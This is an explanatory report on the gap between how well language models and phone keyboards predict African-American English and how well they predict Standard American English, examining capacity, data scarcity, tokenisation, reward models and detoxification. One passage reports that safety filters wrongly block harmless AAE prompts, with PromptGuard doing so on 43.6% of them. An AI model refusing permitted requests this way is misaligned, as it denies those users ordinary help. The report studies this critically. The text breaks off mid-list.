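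A model that can recognise AAE features may still not use them. De Timmerman and colleagues gave two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, five-turn stretches of conversation and asked for the next turn. A classifier found AAE features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken, though the human figure is approximate because it comes from only 100 turns. Gemini with its reasoning mode on was the best at detecting the features when asked to, but used them least in its own turns. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six open models gave SAE continuations lower perplexity even after AAE text. All of these models had been further trained to follow instructions, which may account for some of their preference for SAE, so the results cannot be attributed to average-loss training alone.

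### Limited capacity

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small model may have too few to keep separate predictions for every dialect, even when the context makes the dialect clear.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for a model's loss, in which N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text:

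L = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₀ is the irreducible loss, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Unlimited text would eliminate the last term but not the middle one, so a small model has some loss that no amount of text can remove.

In a simplified mathematical setting where a small model has room for only N features, it minimises average loss by learning the N features with the highest product of frequency and usefulness. This puts a rare dialect at a disadvantage. A feature that saves 0.5 nats per word in 0.2% of the text lowers the average loss by 0.001 nats per word. A feature that saves only 0.002 nats per word in the rest of the text lowers it by about twice as much, so a model with room for one of the two learns the second.

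Huang and colleagues checked the theory on language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted made-up tasks into ordinary training text at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The models also learned less when the same number of examples came in widely separated bursts. Small models tended to lose what they had learned from one rare example, because updates from common text erased it before the next one arrived. Larger models retained more and could build on it.

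These tasks involved arbitrary symbols, whereas AAE shares most of its words and grammar with SAE. A model can learn much of what it needs for AAE from SAE text, so AAE should require less additional capacity than an unrelated task. This overlap doesn't help at places like "is" and "be", where the same words lead to different continuations in the two dialects.

Research on multilingual models gives some idea of how much performance suffers when languages share a model. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and found that adding languages tended to raise the loss on each, but less in larger models. They estimate that a model can serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and is trained on 2.74 times as much text in total. Making the model larger reduced the penalty more than adding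 text did. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that the penalty mainly affects small models and may be slight in very large ones.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a fixed-size model's performance fell by about 40% by the time it covered twelve languages, even though the total amount of text grew with each one. When the total was held constant, performance fell by about 52%, so the extra text reduced the loss but did not prevent it. These results do not cleanly separate the effects of capacity and data, because the experiment could not distinguish a shortage of parameters from interference between languages, and each language got less text when the total was fixed.

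If dialects behave at all like languages in this respect, capacity matters more for a compact model on a phone than for a large one on a server. A longer context gives the model more text to use but does not increase its capacity.

### Too few examples

A large model that can detect AAE must still estimate the next word an AAE writer will use. Suppose its training data contain a certain AAE phrase only ten times, and the next word is "be" with a true probability of 0.6 and "is" otherwise. In about nine cases out of ten, the ten examples will contain "be" four to eight times, so an estimate based on them alone could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. In about one case in six, "be" will appear four times or fewer, and the model will wrongly rank "is" first. With 10,000 examples, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point of the true probability.

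Chen and colleagues call this variance, and more AAE text directly reduces it. They found that error on a group tends to fall along a curve of the form c/n^b + δ, where n is the number of examples from that group and δ is a floor that more examples cannot lower. The early examples reduce error the most, so adding text helps more when a dialect has very little. In the "is/be" example, by contrast, the model had already learned both groups' usage perfectly, and more AAE text only shifted the compromise between them.

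*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked when models learned each token (a word or fragment of one) and found that they learned rare tokens substantially later than common ones. This particularly disadvantages AAE words with several spellings, such as "finna", because each spelling is rarer than the word as a whole.

Larger models learn more from each rare example, as experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest, but they cannot learn a construction that never appears in their training data. They also improve greatly on common words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell from 4.48 nats in a model with 160 million parameters to 3.38 in one with 6.9 billion. Rare words did not get worse, so the majority did not gain at the minority's expense.

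Longer contexts do little to make up for scarce AAE training text and can make the problem worse. In a model that counts word sequences, any three-word sequence in AAE is rarer than the two-word sequence inside it, so the model has fewer examples to count. Scarcity affects neural models less because they can generalise from similar contexts, including SAE ones, but this can also lead them to predict SAE patterns in AAE sentences.

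Comparing models of different sizes is a rough way to tell these causes apart. If a shortage of parameters were the main problem, the gap between dialects should narrow as models grow. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, found that perplexity on African-American-aligned and white-aligned tweets improved at roughly the same rate, so the gap did not close. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) also found that larger models were not inherently more robust to AAE, although it tested reasoning questions rather than next-word prediction. Both results suggest that capacity was not the main bottleneck in the larger models of the time, and they fit scarce examples or hidden dialects better. Some of the gap in Gopher's results may also exist because the two sets of tweets were not equally predictable.

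## How much worse are next-word predictions for African-American English?

Recent comparisons of matched texts consistently show that language models predict AAE less well than SAE, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of text. Perplexity is about 1.7 times as high in AAE for reasoning problems written in both dialects, and roughly two to five times as high for tweets. The tweet figures probably overstate the effect of dialect because they partly reflect informal spelling and machine-written SAE. None of these figures comes from a phone keyboard or any other auto-complete product.

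### Tweets and their SAE versions

The largest test is *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, an audit from July 2026. The researchers took tweets of at least ten words from the TwitterAAE corpus and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into SAE, which gave them 17,479 pairs they call REAL-AAE. They then split each tweet and each translation into an opening and an ending. For example, they split one tweet into "I was finna call you later" and "but I hadda finish my homework first". The SAE ending has "had to" instead of "hadda".

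The researchers paired each opening, SAE or AAE, with both an SAE and an AAE ending. They then measured the perplexity of the ending given the opening in six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six gave the SAE ending lower perplexity after both kinds of opening, whereas a model that adapts to the writer should give the AAE ending lower perplexity after an AAE opening.

In a second test, each model received an opening and both endings in random order and had to choose the ending that followed best. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

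The table shows results for a test set of 2,000 pairs. The perplexities are for endings in the same dialect as the opening, as when someone keeps writing in one dialect.

| Model | Perplexity, AAE after AAE | Perplexity, SAE after SAE | Ratio | Chose AAE after AAE | Chose SAE after SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 | 39.3% | 89.1% |
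| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 41.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 32.6% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 | 29.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 | 42.9% | 82.9% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, a perplexity of 67.7 on African-American English means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1.5%, compared with about 6.5% in SAE. The perplexities have margins of error of around ±7%, far too small to explain the gap. Comparing perplexities between models is less useful, because models divide text into tokens differently.

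These are the results before the researchers tried to reduce the preference for SAE, mainly through activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs.

The models in the audit also labeled each post as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma-3 gave the two versions of a post different labels in 15% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 53%. Llama often changed its label even between two AAE versions of the same post, so dialect is not the only reason for its inconsistency.

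### Is the SAE too easy?

Gemini's SAE sentences may be easier to predict than a person's would be, partly because Gemini tidied the tweets. One tweet begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and ends "it Would Hang Upp", but the SAE ending has ordinary spelling, punctuation and capitals. Those capitals and the spelling "Upp" are not features of AAE grammar, and plenty of people who don't speak AAE tweeted like this. In another of the audit's examples, the clearest marker of AAE is "wanna", which is common in casual writing in most varieties of English.

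Variable spelling creates a further problem, because the test compares exact strings of text. Suppose that after a certain AAE opening, 80% of writers continue in AAE, divided evenly among ten spellings, and 20% continue in SAE, all with the same spelling. Each AAE string then has a probability of 0.08 and the SAE string has 0.20. Even a perfect model would rate the SAE string as more probable than any single AAE string, although AAE is four times as likely overall. A suggestion bar also ranks exact strings and would show the SAE one first, so this is not purely a flaw in the measurement. But a higher probability for the SAE ending doesn't prove that a model has misidentified the writer's dialect.

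The REAL-AAE corpus allows a fairer comparison, because Gemini also translated each SAE version back into AAE. Comparing the perplexity of these two versions, both written by Gemini, would remove much of the advantage the SAE text gets from being machine-written, and some of the spelling noise. The researchers used the back-translations to check that the translations had preserved meaning and to test the sentiment labels, but did not report their perplexities.

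The translations seem mostly faithful. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of them, and in 91.3% of cases all three agreed on whether the translation kept the original meaning. That figure measures agreement, not the share of translations they approved, although the researchers note that most answers to several of the questions were the same.

The gap remains when people write the SAE versions. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, four AAE speakers wrote standard versions of 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics. Models had more difficulty with the AAE texts, even though the two sets were almost the same length, averaging 16.2 and 16.6 words per text.

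### Unstable choices

The multiple-choice results are much less stable than they appear in the table. When the audit's researchers ran the test on their main data, Gemma-3 chose the AAE ending after AAE openings in 63.4% of cases, compared with 42.9% in the table. DeepSeek-R1 chose the SAE ending after SAE openings in 49% of cases, compared with 76%, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 61%, compared with 89%. The researchers caution that the two sets of figures can't be compared directly because they come from different parts of the corpus. But with 2,000 pairs, chance should change a percentage by only about two points, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

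The results also depend on where the sentences are cut. The researchers normally cut near the middle, at a point where the meaning shifts. When they cut at the exact midpoint instead, all six models chose the AAE ending after AAE openings more than half the time, from 55% for Phi-3 to 66% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute this to bad joins between openings and endings from different versions. The matching ending always fits because it comes from the same sentence as the opening, but the other ending may repeat or omit a word at the join, so models choose it less often for reasons unrelated to dialect. This is plausible, but the researchers used the same word-matching tool to line up the two versions for both methods, and they did not count how often each method produced a bad join.

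Rewording the question made less difference. "Best" might imply correctness, so the researchers also asked for the "most likely" and the "most stylistically consistent" ending. With either wording, Phi-4, Phi-3, Mistral and Llama still chose the SAE ending after AAE text more than half the time.

Because of the problem with joins, the researchers rely mainly on a third measure, the log-probability bias:

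LP = [ln P(S|S) − ln P(A|S)] + [ln P(S|A) − ln P(A|A)]

P(S|A) is the probability of the SAE ending after the AAE opening, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first bracket is the model's preference for the SAE ending after an SAE opening, and the second is the same preference after an AAE opening. The average LP ranged from 35 nats for Llama to 89 for Gemma-3, and was positive for every model wherever the researchers cut the sentences.

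However, a positive LP doesn't show that a model gives SAE a higher probability than AAE after AAE text. If the first bracket is 50 and the second is −10, LP is 40, even though the model gives the matching ending a higher probability in both cases. The perplexity comparison is better evidence on this point, and the multiple-choice percentages deserve little weight.

### The strongest trigger

The researchers also used LP to find which features of AAE are associated with the strongest preference for SAE. They sorted sentences into four classes: non-standard auxiliaries such as "finna" and "we was", aspect markers such as habitual "be", words placed before the verb as in "she done finished", and clause-level constructions, especially negative concord. Clause-level constructions had the highest LP in all six models. Auxiliaries and aspect markers had smaller effects in the same direction.

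This is consistent with what Deas and colleagues reported, that such constructions are rare in C4. The evidence is not conclusive, because the audit compared different sentences rather than versions of the same sentence with and without the feature. LP is also a sum over the whole ending, so a class with longer endings would tend to score higher.

### Reasoning problems in both dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) measured loss on SAE and AAE versions of 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The SAE versions came from published test collections, and AAE speakers had rewritten them for an earlier study. Yang used nine base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

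All nine models had a higher loss on AAE, by 0.56 nats per token on average, with gaps ranging from 0.47 to 0.66. A gap of 0.56 nats means that perplexity is about 1.75 times as high on AAE (e^0.56). The gap did not depend on the model's family or size. Increasing the size of DeepMind's Gopher had not closed the gap either.

Comparing the same problem in two dialects is better than comparing unrelated sets of tweets, as was done for Gopher, but here too the SAE text may have an unfair advantage. Some of the SAE problems have been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on them, while the AAE versions are newer and rarer. Yang replaced the names of programming functions with a generic name to limit memorisation, but the rest of the wording stayed recognisable. People also rarely write logic puzzles in AAE, so the gap on these problems may differ from the gap on a text message.

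### Why the ratios differ

Yang ran a wider set of models on three kinds of text, so we can see how much the kind of text matters. The next table gives the median ratio of AAE perplexity to SAE perplexity for each kind. For comparison, the last column gives the ratio after randomly deleting 5% of the characters from the SAE text.

| Text | Source of the AAE | Source of the SAE | Ratio for AAE | Ratio for 5% deletion |
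|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | AAE speakers' rewrites | Published problems | 1.65 | 1.43 |
| Tweets | Twitter users | Crowd workers' rewrites | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Question-answering text | A program that applies grammar rules | Published text | 3.13 | 3.52 |

The ratio for reasoning problems is 1.65 here instead of 1.75 because it is a median over more models. The 2,019 tweets come from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020), for which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk paired the tweets with SAE versions.

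Deleting the same share of characters triples perplexity on tweets but raises it by less than 50% on reasoning problems. So a change in wording or spelling, dialectal or not, affects perplexity proportionally much less on the reasoning problems. One likely reason is that these problems repeat names, numbers and stock phrases, which remain easy to predict in either version. Tweets are short and give a model little context.

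The kind of text therefore explains much of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. In nats, the gap is about 0.50 on reasoning problems and 1.06 on the tweets with human-written SAE. The six ratios in the July audit have a median of about 4.3, or 1.45 nats. The change from reasoning problems to tweets accounts for about 0.56 of the 0.95-nat difference between the two studies. The SAE written by Gemini may account for some of the remaining 0.39, but the audit also used different tweets and models and scored only the second half of each tweet.

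The method of averaging could also matter. Yang took medians, which a few garbled tweets barely affect, but an average of perplexities is much more sensitive to them. Suppose two equally long tweets have average losses of 3 and 6 nats. Their perplexities are 20 and 403, which average 212, while the exponential of their average loss is 90. If the July audit averaged perplexities over tweets, its hardest tweets would have strongly affected the ratios.

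A ratio of about three is a reasonable estimate for the combined effect of dialect and informal spelling on tweets. The effect of AAE grammar alone is probably smaller, but neither study measures it separately.

### Other varieties of English

The program that produced the AAE question-answering text can also imitate other varieties. Yang found these perplexity ratios relative to the same SAE text:

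| Variety | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Singapore English | 4.92 |
| Indian English | 3.99 |
| AAE | 3.13 |
| Appalachian English | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | 1.46 |

This ranking is not enough to conclude that auto-complete serves Singaporeans worse than Black Americans. The program generates the test sentences by applying rules to SAE sentences, so they were not written by people in Singapore or India. A rule can insert a feature wherever the grammar allows it, while people use features selectively and may use only a few in a message. The ranking may therefore depend on how many rules the program has for each variety and how often it applies them.

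Differences in text length also complicate the comparison. The Singapore and Indian versions tended to contain fewer tokens than the SAE text. If a dialect omits a short word that is easy to predict, average loss rises even if the other words are no harder to predict. For example, if three words have losses of 0.5, 1 and 6 nats, their average is 2.5, for a perplexity of 12. Without the first word, the average is 3.5 and the perplexity is 33. Omitting "is" in AAE can have the same effect, though it was probably small in the set of 346 texts, where the AAE versions had 5,632 words in total and the standard ones 5,665.

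### Earlier tests

Groenwold and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They gave it each tweet without its last five words and compared the five words it generated with the real ending, then did the same with the SAE version. Across all six measures taken together, GPT-2 tended to do better in SAE. The difference was statistically significant for two of them, the number of single words in common and the longest sequence in common. With only five words to match, scores were low in both dialects.

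Groenwold and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare the generated endings. The workers rated the SAE ending higher in quality in 54.5% of cases and the AAE ending in 32.8%, with ties making up the rest. They rated the SAE ending a better fit with the opening in 48.7% of cases and the AAE ending in 36.7%. The researchers did not select these workers for knowledge of AAE, so the ratings may partly reflect attitudes to the dialect.

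One control suggests that attitudes are not the whole explanation. The workers also judged which ending a machine had probably written. When people had written both endings, workers picked the SAE one in 48% of answers and the AAE one in 31%. When GPT-2 had written both, they picked the SAE one in 37% and the AAE one in 42%. The workers evidently found GPT-2's AAE less convincing than people's, rather than regarding all AAE as machine-like.

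A year later, *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined people's word choices instead of their dialects. It used answers from 307 Mechanical Turk workers to 3,085 sentences with the last word missing. For example, half of the people completed "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to" with "cry", while a model's top suggestion was "run". Zhang and colleagues divided the workers into 16 groups by age, gender, education and whether they were white, then measured how often the top suggestion from each of 17 models was among a group's common answers.

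The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups ranged from 3.6 percentage points for the largest GPT-2 to 10.0 for a small version of Google's ELECTRA. Across the models, young non-white men tended to fare worst. The gap fell from 4.9 points in the smallest GPT-2 to 3.6 in the largest, and from 10.0 to 9.0 in ELECTRA, but it grew with model size in RoBERTa (from 4.9 to 6.7), ALBERT (from 4.6 to 6.5) and BERT.

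These changes are small, and the study had only 47 non-white participants spread over eight groups, or about six per group. A few unusual participants could easily produce a difference of one or two points. "Non-white" also covers many people who do not speak AAE, and everyone completed the same prewritten sentences. The study therefore provides some evidence that models match some groups' word choices better than others', but it did not test AAE.

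Zhang and colleagues' measure is still closer than perplexity to what a suggestion bar does, because they checked whether the top-ranked word was one that people in the group had wanted.

### What perplexity leaves out

A ratio of 1.75 or 4.4 doesn't measure how many useful suggestions an AAE writer would lose, because two models with the same average gap can show very different words in the suggestion bar.

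The effect of a gap of 0.56 nats per word depends on how it is spread across words. In one model, every correct word could have 57% of the probability it would have in SAE, such as 0.17 instead of 0.30. Many of these words would still be among the top three, so the writer might notice little difference. In another model, nine words in ten could be equally probable in both dialects, while the tenth has a loss 5.6 nats higher. That would reduce a probability of 0.27 to 0.001, almost certainly removing the word from the suggestion bar. The writer would lose about one suggestion in ten, probably on the words most distinctive of AAE.

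Estimating keystroke savings requires still more information. A missing suggestion for "be" makes little difference because the word is so short. A longer word may appear in the suggestion bar after the writer types one or two letters, so the delay adds only a couple of key presses. Perplexity on whole texts does not measure how soon the word appears, or the work of undoing an unwanted autocorrection.

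Perplexity per token can even move in the wrong direction. When Yang put every other letter of the tweets' SAE versions in capitals, the ratio fell to 0.38, although the text as a whole was plainly no easier to read or predict. This is probably because odd capitals break words into many small fragments, some of which are easy to guess once the word has begun. Unusual AAE spellings may also break into more fragments, so perplexity per token can understate how hard it is to predict whole words, which are what a keyboard has to offer.

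Unlike keyboard models, the models in these studies have between 1 and 70 billion parameters and can represent any spelling. A keyboard's small dictionary could widen the gap, while learning from the phone's owner could narrow it.

Testing an actual product would settle much of this. A researcher could type AAE and SAE messages on a newly reset phone, record the suggestions after every key press, and calculate top-three accuracy and keystroke savings for each dialect. Ideally, people would have written both sets for the same purposes, such as making plans with friends, to avoid the need for machine translation. A second test could use phones whose owners had typed on them for months.

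No one appears to have published such an audit of a commercial keyboard or auto-complete service. The nearest work concerns other products. Blodgett and O'Connor tested commercial language identifiers in 2017, and *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) includes an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Hashimoto and colleagues studied auto-complete with Mechanical Turk workers, but in their own experiment rather than in a commercial product. Keyboard companies could use their own tests to calculate how many keystrokes their products save in AAE compared with SAE, but the public currently has no such figures.

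## Which stages of building a language model produce the gap?

Language models already predict AAE less well than SAE by the end of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text from a large collection. Yang tested base models, which had only been pretrained, and their loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on AAE than on SAE. Two other stages could add to the gap, though the evidence on them is weaker. Before pretraining, developers choose how software will split text into pieces, and afterwards they usually train the model further on people's judgements of its replies.

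### Splitting text into tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), usually by a method called byte-pair encoding. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) explains how this method builds its list of tokens. It starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size, commonly between 30,000 and 200,000. Common words end up as one token, while rarer spellings stay split into several. For example, "doing" might be one token and "doin" two, "do" and "in".

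AAE text therefore tends to need more tokens. Yang ran seven tokenisers on AAE tweets and their human-written SAE versions, and found that AAE took about 0.07 more tokens per word on average. That is about seven extra tokens per 100 words, which is not much. Splitting a word into more tokens also doesn't in itself make the word harder to predict. If a model gives "do" a probability of 0.02 and then gives "in" a probability of 0.5, "doin" has a probability of 0.01, the same as if it were a single token with that probability.

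Token counts also predict the gap poorly in other varieties. Yang's Indian and Singapore English texts had the highest perplexity ratios, even though they used fewer tokens than Standard American English (SAE).

### Feeding the text in letter by letter

Yang tested whether the splitting causes the gap by feeding text to an unchanged model one letter at a time. A tokeniser's list includes single letters, so software can enter "building" as eight separate letters. Both dialects then reach the model in pieces of the same size, so the gap should shrink if the usual splitting caused it.

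Yang gave reasoning problems in both dialects to nine models further trained to follow instructions. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so there was no clear change. Yang also measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Entropy was higher for the AAE version in 93% of the pairs, with either kind of splitting. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from each model's internal state with at least 86% accuracy. A model has to distinguish the dialects to predict both well, so this last result is not in itself a fault.

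When a model reads text letter by letter, any remaining difference must come from the texts themselves or from the model's parameters. AAE text may be less predictable, which could explain the higher entropy, but would not so easily explain why models more often answer the same problem wrongly when it is written in AAE. The accuracy gap therefore suggests that the parameters, and so what the models learned in training, are responsible.

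This doesn't fully rule out the tokeniser as a cause, because the models learned their parameters from text split in the usual way. If seeing "doin" in pieces throughout training made it harder to learn, changing the input after training won't undo that.

Letter-by-letter input can also reduce a model's performance. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose method Yang followed, tested it on three instruction-trained models, which kept 62%, 79% and 91% of their usual performance. Base models did far worse at producing text. At best, about 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words, and their output included "haviin" and "hoome". Zheng and colleagues think both kinds of model treat the input as misspelt, but base models imitate the misspellings, while instruction-trained models have learned to write a separate reply in ordinary spelling. Auto-complete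 has to continue the writer's text, as a base model does, so Yang's result may not carry over to it.

A more direct test is to train the same model several times with different tokenisers. Wegmann and colleagues did this with small BERT models, building the token lists from Wikipedia, medical abstracts, tweets or a mixture of sources. The most important choice was the pre-tokeniser, the rules for where to cut text before any merging. For example, if the rules always separate letters from digits, "2day" can never become a single token. The results show that tokeniser choices affect what a trained model can do, but the study tested classification rather than next-word prediction and used dialect examples produced by a program.

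### Gradients and pretraining

During pretraining, software computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. If the number is 2, lowering the parameter by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.002. The software uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

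Two texts have similar gradients if training on them would adjust the model in similar ways. Yang measured how similar the gradients were with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Storing a number for each of several billion parameters is impractical, so Yang compressed every gradient to 8,192 numbers with a method that roughly preserves similarity.

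Across nine base models, the gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem were less similar on average than those for two unrelated SAE problems (0.35 versus 0.57). The similarity between versions was almost the same whether or not a model solved both, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain the result.

The figures don't establish Yang's conclusion that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so a value of 0.35 means that the gradients differ, not that the AAE gradient is worse. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the exact words of a text, so two texts with different words should produce different gradients even when they mean the same thing. The SAE problems may also resemble one another because of their format. The planning problems, for instance, share a stock instruction about following ordering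 constraints.

Yang did not report the similarity between two unrelated AAE problems. If it were also about 0.57, the gradients would mostly reflect the texts' wording, and AAE would not look harder to learn. When Yang altered the SAE text, deleting 15% of its characters gave a similarity of 0.36 to the original, and capitalizing random letters gave 0.34. Surface changes to a text are evidently enough to produce a value as low as the one for AAE.

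The gradients do support a narrower conclusion about how much SAE text helps with AAE. After a small training step on one text, the loss on a second text falls by roughly

step size × length of the second text's gradient × cosine similarity

If all the gradients are equally long, a training step on an SAE problem lowers the loss on its AAE version about 61% as much as it lowers the loss on an unrelated SAE problem (0.35/0.57). SAE text would help a model predict AAE, but less than it helps with other SAE text. This difference would matter a great deal when nearly all the training text is SAE. The 61% is a rough figure because AAE gradients may be longer, which would raise it, and because gradients in a finished model may differ from those earlier in training.

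The base models' loss is still better evidence of a gap by the end of pretraining than the gradients are. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the scarcity of AAE text, how much from the tokeniser, and how much from the AAE versions being inherently less predictable.

### Training on human preferences

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training. They train it on examples of instructions and good replies, then often on people's choices of the better of two replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score replies, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If the reward model gives AAE low scores, the chatbot may learn to avoid AAE even if it could predict AAE well after pretraining.

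*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found such a bias in 17 reward models. The study used grammar and spelling rules to turn 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, into AAE. Yang later tested ten reward models and found no consistent preference, but changed a different part of the conversation.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
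| Yang | Dialect of the question | The correct answer | Higher scores for SAE in programming, for AAE in logic and planning |
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Dialect of the prompt and both replies | Which reply was better | About 4 points less accurate in AAE; a significant drop in 12 of 17 models |
| Mire and colleagues, replies to AAE | Dialect of the reply | The AAE prompt | Higher scores for SAE replies in all 17 models |
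| Mire and colleagues, human-written text | Dialect of the text | The meaning, with no prompt | Higher scores for SAE in six models, for AAE in nine, no significant difference in two |

Yang's average differences were +0.43 in programming, −0.08 in logic and −0.14 in planning, where a positive number favours SAE. The difference in mathematics was too small to distinguish from zero. All these effects were small relative to the spread of the scores. The preference also depended on the starting model. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured SAE on average, while one the same institute built on the instruction-trained version favoured AAE.

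These results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because preference training compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives an SAE reply 5 points and an AAE reply 4. If it adds two points to both because the prompt is in AAE, the SAE reply still scores one point higher. Yang's test measures something like those two extra points, which have little influence on the dialect a chatbot learns to use. The test with AAE prompts and replies in either dialect measures the one-point difference, so it is more relevant to what the chatbot learns.

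The weakness of that test is that its AAE may be unnatural. In an earlier evaluation, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated text altered by the same spelling rules an average of 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the reward models' low scores may therefore be due to odd text. When Mire and colleagues used AAE written by people, the results were mixed, although most of that text was tweets, which reward models are not designed to score. There is fairly good evidence that reward models penalise a chatbot reply after a program has turned it into AAE, but much less evidence that they penalise AAE written by people.

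Neither study used its reward models to train a chatbot, so neither shows how much preference training changes a model's predictions. Tests of finished chatbots, such as the audit in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, can't show this either. De Timmerman and colleagues recommend changes to both pretraining and post-training data but did not test them separately.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared models before and after post-training, though not on AAE. The task was to work out what a speaker in a dialogue meant. The base version of Mistral, an open model, got about 8% right in American, Indian and Nigerian English alike. After instruction training, its accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian, which opened a gap between them. Post-training can apparently produce a dialect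 gap in understanding, and it might do the same for next-word prediction in AAE.

### Training against toxic output

Developers also try to stop models from producing abusive text, and two studies from 2021 found that this made AAE harder to predict. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods for doing this to GPT-2 and measured perplexity on tweets that a toxicity classifier had rated harmless. Perplexity rose disproportionately on AAE. One method, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. Perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on SAE without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest GeDi setting tested.

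The figure of 400 comes from an extreme setting, but with every method, the gap grew as the method was applied more strongly. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that these methods rely on. People who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, so a model that learns from their labels to avoid abuse also learns to avoid AAE.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested the effect of removing documents that a classifier rated as toxic from the pretraining data. With the usual training text, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.53 nats on African-American-aligned tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones. Filtering raised the loss on both sets, but more on the African-American-aligned tweets, which the classifier was also more likely to flag as toxic.

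Here the researchers changed the training text and trained new models, so they could attribute the wider gap to the filter. Yang inspects only finished models, without training any. This method can locate differences between the dialects at several stages, but it can't prove which stage caused the gap. To prove that, a researcher would have to change one stage at a time, such as the tokeniser or the amount of AAE in the training text, retrain the model and measure its loss on the same AAE messages.

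Evidence on safety measures newer than the 2021 methods is mixed. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety systems for image generators. One, PromptGuard, wrongly intervened on 43.6% of harmless AAE prompts, 23.4 percentage points more than for SAE, while another, SLD, did so on 0.6%, slightly less than for SAE. Zhou and colleagues compared the usual version of Llama 3.1 8B with one that lacked safety training. The version without it was about 1% less accurate on AAE questions and answered them in even simpler language, so removing safety training would not necessarily help AAE writers. None of these recent tests measured next-word prediction.

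### Which stages matter for a small keyboard model?

Gboard's next-word model works with whole words instead of splitting them into fragments, so the equivalent decision is which words to include in its dictionary. Leaving out a word like "finna" can matter far more than using 0.07 extra tokens per word.

Small keyboard models and large language models both learn to predict text from examples, so scarce AAE text affects both. Keyboard models don't normally go through preference training, because they suggest single words and write no replies for people to compare. A list of words that the keyboard must never suggest can still affect AAE writers, much as a toxicity filter does. Every stage, including preference training, can affect writing tools built on chatbots, such as those in some email and document editors.

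## How do phone keyboards learn, and what happens to rare dialect words?

Keyboard makers can train on private messages, which web crawlers never reach, so AAE may well make up a larger share of their training text than of text collected from the web. But to protect privacy, they limit how much any one person's typing can affect the shared model, and those limits make uncommon words harder to learn.

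### Averaging changes from thousands of phones

Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses a method called federated learning. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), a proof of concept dates from 2017. In the original version, the typed text stays on the phone, and each round of training has four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to several thousand phones.
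2. Each phone trains its copy on text that its owner has typed.
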